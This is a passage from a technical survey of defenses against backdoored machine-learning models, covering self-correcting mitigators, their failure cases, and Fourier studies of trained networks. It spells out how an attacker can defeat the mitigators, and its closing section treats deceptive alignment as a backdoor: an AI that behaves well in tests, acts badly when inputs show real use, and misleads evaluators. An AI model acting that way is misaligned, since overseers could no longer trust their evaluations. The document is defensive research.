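| Fourier (Theorem 6.3) | Uniform over n-bit strings | Some τ-heavy function has a square loss of at most (τ/6)² | Square loss of at most (τ/6)² |
| Linear (Theorem 7.1) | Uniform over a known convex region | Within δ/(20n) of an affine function on 99% of inputs | Within δ/(20n) of the label on 99% of inputs |
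| Polynomial (Theorem 7.12) | Uniform over a known convex region | Within δ₁/(4(80nd²)^d) of a polynomial of degree d, on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | Equally close to the labels, on all but 1/(20d) of inputs |

They also assume that the model is one fixed function. Small examples show what can go wrong without each condition.

**A known input distribution.** Suppose bit 1 of a return, x₁, records whether the taxpayer is married, bit 2, x₂, records whether the return names a spouse, and the two always match on real returns. Let the true label be x₁. Eve can deliver x₁ or x₂ as her model, and both are always correct on real returns. The Fourier mitigator also queries strings in which the two bits differ, so it lists {1} for the first model and {2} for the second. The trusted labels give a coefficient of 1 in both cases. Eve's choice of model therefore determines how the cleaned model will label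 any return on which the bits differ.

The linear mitigator has a similar weakness. Suppose the IRS assumes that incomes are spread evenly between zero and $1 million, but all real incomes are below $100,000. Eve's model estimates the tax exactly for real incomes and is $5,000 too high for incomes above $100,000. For a taxpayer who earns $50,000, about 85% of the pairs the mitigator draws have both points above $100,000. Each of those pairs gives an estimate that is exactly $5,000 too high, so the median is also $5,000 too high.

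**Labels close to the class.** Let τ be ½ and let the true label be the score ½x₁ + 0.29x₂, which isn't close enough to any ½-heavy function. Eve can replace 0.29 with either 0.24 or 0.34. Both models have a square loss of 0.0025, well below the limit of about 0.0069. But the search keeps every coefficient above ⅓ and drops every coefficient below ¼, so it lists {2} only for the model with 0.34. Eve's choice therefore determines whether the cleaned model uses bit 2.

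For the linear mitigator, suppose there is one input variable, spread evenly over a range, and the true label jumps from $0 to $1,000 in the middle, exactly at x*. Half of the pairs give an estimate of $0 and half give $1,000. Eve can tip the median either way by changing her answers on the 1% of inputs right next to the jump, on one side or the other.

**A sufficiently accurate model.** Let x* be the center of the unit ball in 100 dimensions, and let Eve's model be $5,000 too high at every point within 0.988 of the center. These points make up 30% of the volume, and about 62% of the pairs that pass the filter include at least one of them. The point nearer to x* always gets a weight of at least 1, so each of these pairs gives an estimate at least $5,000 too high. Since most pairs do this, the median is also at least $5,000 too high.

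The defense assumes that the model is one fixed function, a condition inferred from the order of quantifiers in the definition of security. Eve might instead sell access to an online service that stores earlier queries. With two or more inputs, the service can find x* after two pairs of queries, because each pair lies on a line through x* and the two lines cross there. It can then answer the first query of each later pair correctly and set the second answer to produce whatever estimate Eve wants, so she controls the median too. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, because the random returns in the test don't form pairs that line up with a common point. The IRS can prevent the attack by running the model on its own computers and resetting it after every query.

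### Checking the assumption about the truth

Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, showed how to estimate how well the best linear function fits when there is too little data to find the function itself. If the variances and correlations of the n inputs are known, on the order of √n labeled samples are enough. The labels can be arbitrary, apart from a condition that limits extreme values.

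A simple estimator shows how this is possible. It assumes the data have been shifted and rescaled so that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each coordinate and the label have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear function then has coefficient vector β, the expected value of y·x, and leaves a fraction 1 − |β|² of the label's variance unexplained. For two independent samples (x, y) and (x′, y′), the product of y, y′ and the inner product of x and x′ has expected value |β|². Each product is very noisy, but m samples provide about m²/2 pairs to average over.

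The estimate's error is on the order of √(n + m)/m. With a million inputs and 100,000 labels, this is about 1% of the variance, ignoring constant factors. Learning the function itself would take on the order of a million labels.

This is much too coarse to confirm what Theorem 7.1 requires. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the true labels had to be within five cents of an affine function. If tax bills have a standard deviation of $10,000, the square of a five-cent error is 2.5 × 10^−11 of the variance, and the same formula would require more than 10^21 labels. The method is more useful for ruling the assumption out, for instance if a linear function explains only 60% of the variance. Even that result isn't conclusive, because Theorem 7.1 allows 1% of labels to be arbitrary, and a few enormous labels can account for most of the variance.

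The IRS can do better by fitting an affine function to Eve's answers, instead of using the local mitigator, and checking it against 300 newly audited returns. If the function is within five cents of the label on all 300, the IRS can be 95% sure that the true labels are within five cents of an affine function on at least 99% of returns. This holds even though the function came from Eve's answers, because she had no influence over the audits.

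A similar check works for the Fourier mitigator, which gives the IRS an explicit list of coefficients. In the majority example, the estimates were 0.46, 0.53, 0.49 and −0.52, so the function they define is 0.45-heavy. By Parseval's identity, its square loss is 0.04² + 0.03² + 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.003, which is below the limit of (0.45/6)², or about 0.0056. If the IRS confirms this loss on fresh labels, it has shown that the true labels are close enough to a heavy function.

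These checks don't test whether the inputs are uniform. In the marriage example, the cleaned model is perfect on real returns whichever model Eve delivers. The IRS could notice that two columns in its records are identical. But if the product of some large, unknown set of bits equals 1 on nearly all real returns, Eve could exploit this pattern in the same way, and finding it from the returns alone would be as hard as learning parity with noise.

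*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced a way to combine learning with a check of the inputs. The testable learner may return no function, but only if the inputs don't follow the assumed distribution. If it returns a function, that function's error must be at most ε above the lowest error achieved by any function in the class, whatever the distribution. When the assumed distribution is normal, the check compares averages of products of the inputs' coordinates with the values expected under that distribution.

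Such checks can greatly increase the number of samples needed. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) cites the example of monotone functions, where changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. Learning them on uniform inputs takes roughly 2^√n samples, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that testable learning takes a number exponential in n.

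Lange and Qiao prove that queries hardly help a testable learner. If one can learn a class with queries in time t, then an ordinary learner can do it from random samples alone in time polynomial in t. They show this by using the testable learner to decide whether the labels of random inputs follow a rule in the class or are coin tosses. In the simplest case, where each rule gives both labels equally often, the procedure is as follows:

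1. Toss a coin for every possible input to define a random function f.
2. Keep only the samples whose label agrees with f.
3. Run the testable learner on these samples, and answer its queries with f.

If the labels are coin tosses, each sample survives with probability ½ regardless of its input, so the inputs remain uniform and the learner must output a function. Because f is random, this function is wrong on about half of new samples. If the labels follow a rule in the class, f agrees with that rule on every surviving sample, so the learner must either refuse or output an accurate function. The learner's behavior therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though the answers to its queries were coin tosses. Earlier work shows how to turn a procedure that distinguishes them into a learner that uses only random samples.

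Therefore, if learning parity with noise is hard, a testable learner can't learn functions of log₂ n unknown bits in polynomial time, even with queries. Lange and Qiao prove a similar limit, without any hardness assumption, for algorithms that use queries only to estimate averages, such as Kushilevitz and Mansour's.

The queries in their theorem return true labels, which are the best answers Eve's model could give. But the theorem doesn't carry over directly to mitigators. Its proof relies on the fact that a testable learner has to answer whenever the inputs are uniform, even if the labels are pure noise. A mitigator could refuse when the labels are noise, because it only has to work when they are close to the class. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a mitigator that checks its inputs and is still faster than retraining.

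## Whether real tasks and trained networks have the needed structure

Each of the three mitigators needs true labels close to one of three kinds of function: a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a function with only large Fourier coefficients. Goldwasser and colleagues end their 2024 paper by asking whether broader families of functions would also work, especially ones common in real data. Computer scientists know random self-reductions for many other problems, and researchers have measured the Fourier coefficients of trained networks to try to explain them, though neither group was studying backdoors.

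### Linear algebra with a program that is mostly wrong

Matrix multiplication has had a self-corrector since the early 1990s. To multiply A by B over a finite field, the user draws random matrices R and S and uses the identity

AB = (A + R)(B + S) − (A + R)S − R(B + S) + RS.

Each of the four products on the right involves a uniformly random pair of matrices, so a majority vote works if the program is wrong on fewer than one pair in eight.

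From 2022 on, researchers extended this to programs that are right on only a small share α of inputs, at first with tools from additive combinatorics. The extension is possible because the user can recognize a correct answer. To check whether C = AB, the user draws a random vector v and compares Cv with A(Bv). For n × n matrices, the check takes on the order of n² steps, far fewer than any known method of multiplying them.

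The newest method, from Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, also covers systems of linear equations. To solve Mx = y with a program that rarely succeeds, the user takes a random walk through related systems:

1. Draw random vectors u and v, and let R = I + uvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.
2. If R is invertible, which is the case when 1 + vᵀu isn't zero, replace M with RM and y with Ry.
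3. Ask the program to solve the new system, and check its answer by substituting it into the equations.
4. Repeat until an answer passes.

The solution never changes, because R multiplies both sides. Modulo 7, for example, let M have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and let y be (4, 1), so that x is (3, 5). With u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the new matrix has rows (2, 5) and (1, 2), the new right-hand side is (3, 6), and (3, 5) still solves the system. Each update takes only about n² steps, whereas multiplying M by an arbitrary random matrix would cost as much as the problem itself. (The full method also randomizes the right-hand side, by adding Mz for a random z and subtracting z from the answer.)

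The walk quickly reaches matrices on which the program succeeds. Couteau and colleagues illustrate this with a program whose success depends on one linear function of M, such as the sum of its diagonal entries. Adding uvᵀ changes that sum by vᵀu, which is equally likely to be any element of the field unless u is zero. If we ignore the requirement that the matrix stay invertible, one step therefore makes every value of the sum about equally likely.

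If the program takes time T, the whole procedure takes on the order of (T + n^(2+o(1)))/α steps. For matrix multiplication, the same approach takes (T + n²)/α steps and works for every pair of matrices. Couteau and colleagues' method works even with programs that never return a fully correct product. Modulo 2, random guessing gets half the entries right, and a program that gets 51% right is enough for exact multiplication. The extra computation grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the advantage over guessing. In earlier methods that needed no cryptographic assumption, it grew at least exponentially in 1/ε over small fields.

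For linear systems, the guarantee excludes up to a 2^(−n^0.32) fraction of matrices. This bound becomes tiny for large enough n, but at n = 1,000 it is still about one in 550, and an attacker who chooses the input could pick an excluded matrix. Couteau and colleagues call closing this gap their main open problem. Solving a linear system lacks the low-degree structure of matrix multiplication, where each entry of the product is a degree-2 polynomial in the inputs.

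These correctors tolerate so many errors because the user knows exactly which function the program should compute. The IRS doesn't know the function that separates fraudulent tax returns from honest ones, and it can't check a prediction without an audit. The results therefore add more to the theory of faulty programs than to the defense of purchased models.

### Searching for reductions automatically

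For four decades, experts derived random self-reductions by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), by Erata, Paradise and colleagues including Shafi Goldwasser, presents a tool called Bitween that searches for them. Bitween runs a program at random values of x and r, and also at x + r, x − r and x·r. It then forms all products of the outputs up to degree 2 or 3 and uses linear regression to find an equation relating them. It rounds the coefficients to simple fractions and verifies the equation with computer algebra.

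One of its discoveries concerns the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which many networks use to produce probabilities. From 15 random samples, Bitween found the first known reduction for it:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)·(1 − σ(r)) / (σ(x + r) + σ(r) − 2σ(x + r)·σ(r)).

If σ(x + r) is 0.9 and σ(r) is 0.75, the formula gives σ(x) = 0.225/0.3 = 0.75. It works because the odds, σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)), equal e^x, so dividing the odds at x + r by the odds at r gives the odds at x.

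Erata and colleagues tested Bitween on 80 functions from scientific computing and machine learning. With the five fixed queries, it found reductions for 43, averaging five seconds each. When a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, could propose its own queries and call Bitween's tools, the number rose to 64 (80%). Without the tools, the same model found reductions for 64% of the functions and returned 172 formulas that failed verification, compared with 26 when it had the tools. One of the new reductions is for e^(x²), where multiplying the values at x and y gives the value at √(x² + y²). The model with the tools also found reductions for all 17 functions in an additional set on matrices, quaternions and similar objects.

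A defender can't use most of these formulas as they stand. Erata and colleagues' definition requires each query to be uniformly distributed, but x + r does not meet this requirement on an interval of real numbers. Small errors in the model's outputs can also produce large errors in the estimate. For example, when x = 1 and r = 8, a model that returns σ(9) just 0.0001 too low gives an estimate of 0.60 for σ(1) instead of 0.73.

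Computer algebra can verify an identity only for a function with a known formula, and there is no known formula for fraud. The IRS could still search Eve's model for identities, then use trusted labels to test any it found. A failed search would prove little because, as Erata and colleagues point out, a reduction may need queries or degrees that the search didn't cover.

### Fourier coefficients of trained networks

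Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) found that training fits the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. For inputs made of bits, *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Gorji and co-authors that networks are biased toward Fourier coefficients on small subsets of the bits, which makes functions that depend on large subsets harder to learn.

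In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) looked for this bias in the language models GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa by measuring how strongly the output depends on each of 256 input tokens (words or pieces of words). In each model, five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. Ten is the most possible, but even five such tokens, 2% of the input, have at least half of the influence.

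Haris and colleagues also estimated how much of the models' Fourier weight is on high-degree terms by adding noise to all the inputs at once. If each noisy input has correlation ρ with the original, a term of degree k contributes only ρ^k of its weight to the correlation between the two outputs, so a model whose output barely changes can have little weight on high degrees. For example, with ρ = 0.9, if the correlation between outputs is 1% below its maximum, at most 1.3% of the weight can be at degree 15 or above. They report upper limits for that weight of 0.0005 for GPT-2 and about 0.02 for BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, and label these figures as percentages.

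Low degree alone doesn't make the Fourier mitigator's list short. With 256 tokens there are about 4 × 10^22 subsets of up to 14 tokens, and the Fourier weight could be spread over any number of them. The analysis also uses normally distributed inputs instead of bits.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. It takes one text, replaces random subsets of its words or sentences with a placeholder, and records how the model's output changes. Each word or sentence is either present or masked, so for that text the output is a function of n bits, and all 2^n masks are equally likely. A sparse Fourier transform then finds the large coefficients without going through all the subsets. For texts of around 1,000 to 2,000 words, this takes about 43,000 queries.

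The table shows how well the resulting formula predicts the output for new masks. R² is the share of the output's variance that the formula explains.

| Task and model | Length of text | Coefficients | R² | Best R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, DistilBERT | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Movie reviews, DistilBERT | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Movie reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
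| Questions on a paragraph, Llama 3.2 3B | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions on several articles, Llama 3.2 3B | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Just 82 of more than 2^1,000 coefficients explain 71% of the variance, but the Fourier mitigator needs a much closer fit. The smallest of the 82 accounts for at most 0.87% of the variance, and Theorem 6.3 allows the unexplained part to be at most 1/36 of that, or 0.024%. The actual unexplained part is 29%, about 1,200 times too large. For the shortest reviews, the fit is almost perfect but uses more than a third of all possible coefficients.

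*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of model queries the search needs about tenfold by using a further regularity. When a large coefficient involves several words, the subsets with one of those words removed usually have large coefficients too. In 20 samples from each of two tasks, this was true of more than 80% of such subsets on average. The method fits a collection of decision trees to the model's outputs and reads the coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients then predict the outputs as well as the full set. But the method isn't guaranteed to find every large coefficient, so Eve could try to build a model for which it misses some.

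Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, adapted the Goldreich–Levin search to trained networks, including a classifier of handwritten digits and a RoBERTa model that recognizes emotions. They had to change the algorithm because a network's outputs on uniformly random bits are almost no guide to how it handles real inputs. Their version treats the output as zero on any input that doesn't occur in the data.

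This can give redundant subsets large coefficients. In one example from Reing and colleagues, there are five bits but only four inputs occur. On those inputs, bits 3 and 4 both equal the product of bits 1 and 2, bit 5 is always 1, and the output equals bit 3. Eight subsets then have equally large coefficients, including {3}, {4}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, although one bit is enough to predict the output. They add a filter that discards redundant subsets, which makes the result easier to interpret.

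Redundancy is also a security problem, as the two matching marriage fields showed earlier. A filter that picks the simplest description might stop Eve from choosing among interchangeable patterns, but Reing and colleagues designed their filter for honestly trained networks and prove nothing about attackers.

### From the model to the ground truth

All these measurements describe models, but the mitigators' guarantees depend on the ground truth. The difference is especially large in the masking experiments, where a review missing half its words may have no true sentiment. The formula in those experiments also holds for only one text. A defender could use it to predict the output for the full text from masked versions, but Eve could corrupt all the masked versions of that text without noticeably changing the model's average accuracy. Randomized smoothing has the same weakness.

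A model can also be much simpler than the rule that produced its training data. Suppose a return is fraudulent exactly when three boxes are all ticked, and each box is ticked on half of all returns. A faulty scanner records each box wrongly 25% of the time. Even when a record shows three ticks, the chance that all three are real is only 0.75³, or 42%, so the most accurate model is a constant that always predicts "honest".

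In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They flipped random bits in the training inputs but kept the labels of the original inputs. The transformers could still learn majority votes over an odd number of bits and parities of a few bits. For both, the true function is also the best predictor from noisy inputs. On random functions of a few bits, the transformers usually failed to find the true function, even though their accuracy on noisy test data was nearly the best possible. Peters and colleagues attribute this failure to the transformers' bias toward simple functions, since the best predictor from noisy inputs is usually simpler than the true function.

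A simple model with a known loss limits how far the truth can be from a simple function, as in the earlier checks on the ground truth. But if the model is wrong on 10% of returns, the true labels of those returns could follow any pattern, and the mitigator's error limit is much lower than 10%.

In some biological tasks, the true function itself may have a sparse Fourier expansion. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* treats each possible mutation in a protein or other sequence as a bit and writes the measured fitness of a variant as a Fourier expansion. Uniformly random inputs are also more realistic here, because a laboratory can often build the combinations it wants to test. *Direct estimation of genotype fitness from time series* simulates fitness landscapes with ten sites and makes about 5% of the 1,024 coefficients nonzero, to match the sparsity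 of real landscapes.

But a sparse function isn't necessarily Fourier-heavy. The simulation draws the nonzero coefficients from a normal distribution, so some are very small. The smallest of 51 such values is typically about 1/40 of the standard deviation. With τ that small, Theorem 6.3 would require the model's square loss to be below about one three-millionth of the total variance.

The 2024 paper is theoretical, and none of the studies described here applies its mitigators to a trained network. The Fourier experiments show that parts of the method can run on real networks, but they don't test whether it removes a backdoor.

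### Whether language has a random self-reduction

The notes for Vafa's April 2026 lecture leave open whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way." A full reduction would turn any question into several others, each looking like a randomly chosen ordinary question, and would provide a rule for combining their answers.

Random self-reducibility is a demanding requirement for language tasks. Erata and colleagues describe using the sigmoid reduction to keep an input x private by asking one computer for σ(r) and another for σ(x + r). Neither query alone would reveal x if the queries had the right distribution. If language had a similar reduction, a person could get an answer to a private legal question by sending unrelated-looking questions to separate services, without revealing anything about the case to any of them. This is possible for questions that amount to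 arithmetic, but nobody knows how to do it for a question about whether a contract is valid.

Paraphrasing is a natural candidate for randomizing questions, because it changes the question but not the answer, as Goldwasser and Micali did when they multiplied a number by a random square. But a paraphrased question about a company is still about that company, so paraphrasing would not help if Eve had corrupted every answer about it. Such corruption would hardly change the model's overall accuracy.

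A weaker reduction might still be useful. Suppose the related questions are drawn from only a share p of ordinary questions but otherwise follow the same distribution. Errors can then be at most 1/p times as common among them as overall. If the model is wrong on 1% of all questions and p is 10%, at most a tenth of the related questions get wrong answers, and a vote could correct them. If p is 1%, all the answers could be wrong. The defender therefore needs related questions that cover a wide range of subjects but whose answers still determine the answer to the original question. Paraphrases don't cover a wide enough range. Another question in the lecture notes is whether a defender could combine local smoothing with methods that use the global structure of a task.

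### Using what is known about the model

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose no longer treating the suspect model as a black box. A defender might assume that the model belongs to a certain class, such as networks with a particular architecture, or use its weights to build more sophisticated reductions.

Restricting the class of models can rule out hidden backdoors. Suppose the true function and Eve's model are both polynomials of degree 3 modulo 101. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most 3/101 of inputs, so a model that is wrong anywhere is wrong on at least 97% of inputs, and an ordinary accuracy test would catch every backdoor. Large neural networks are far more flexible, and many attacks have changed their answers on a few inputs while leaving the rest almost untouched. A useful restriction would have to allow a good model but exclude one that is wrong only on rare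 inputs, and the defender would have to be able to verify that a model satisfies it.

The obfuscation result of Christiano and colleagues shows that access to the weights doesn't help against every program. A white-box reduction would have to use specific properties of the architecture or the ground truth, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't propose one.

### A model that hides its aims

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work, explains in a post how deceptive alignment resembles a backdoor. A deceptively aligned AI system behaves well only in training, so a situation that reveals it is no longer in training acts as the trigger. Ordinary training creates this backdoor without anyone planting it, and so takes the place of the attacker in the theory.

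The post adds to the authors' doubts about relearning the model. Any method that replaces a strange function with a more normal one works only if the backdoored function is the strange one. But pursuing a goal strategically may be a deeper and more general way of solving problems than following many separate rules, so such a method might favor the deceptive system.

Canonicalization avoids some of these problems because it works for any input, not just a random one, and its result depends on the true labels instead of on a similar training run. Here, the ground truth would be the right response to each situation, as judged by trusted people. Average accuracy would be the share of ordinary situations in which the system responds acceptably. The random related inputs would be other ordinary situations, and the right responses to a few of them would together determine the right response to the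 original one. Each query would look like an ordinary input, so a system without memory couldn't detect the check from any single query.

Such a reduction would have to work for judgments about behavior, where even the labels are uncertain. Suppose two evaluators independently judge whether actions are acceptable, and they disagree in 20% of situations. Any fixed set of yes-or-no answers then conflicts with a randomly chosen evaluator at least 10% of the time. Even under the looser condition derived earlier, the Fourier mitigator tolerates an error rate of at most about 4.2%. If the system has learned to mislead its evaluators, their labels will contain the resulting errors, and so will the canonical model.

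Many tasks also have more than one good answer. A defender can take the median of several tax estimates but not of several essays. ARC suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring bits that only affect the phrasing. A mitigator would then need a known structure for each remaining bit. If several answers were acceptable, the mitigator would also have to keep the model from choosing among them to pursue its own aims.

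The analogy is weakest when misbehavior is common outside training. ARC argues that misbehavior must be rare during training, because training would otherwise remove it. That would still allow a system to respond well in 99.9% of tests and badly whenever its input showed signs of real use. If the mitigator's queries contained those signs, nearly all the answers would be bad, and the vote would return a bad answer. Removing the signs would produce good answers, but only about test situations. The defender would then need a reduction from real situations to test situations, and would have to know that the right responses to both follow the same rule.

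ARC sees some hope in developers' ability to observe the whole training process. In the obfuscation attack, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily recognize the backdoor, and training records might reveal similar information about a deceptive system. Vafa's lecture notes describe how a developer could also prove cryptographically that they trained the model as promised. This could stop Eve from tampering with the training procedure, though not from using false data. It would not help against deceptive alignment, because in that case the developer trains the model honestly.
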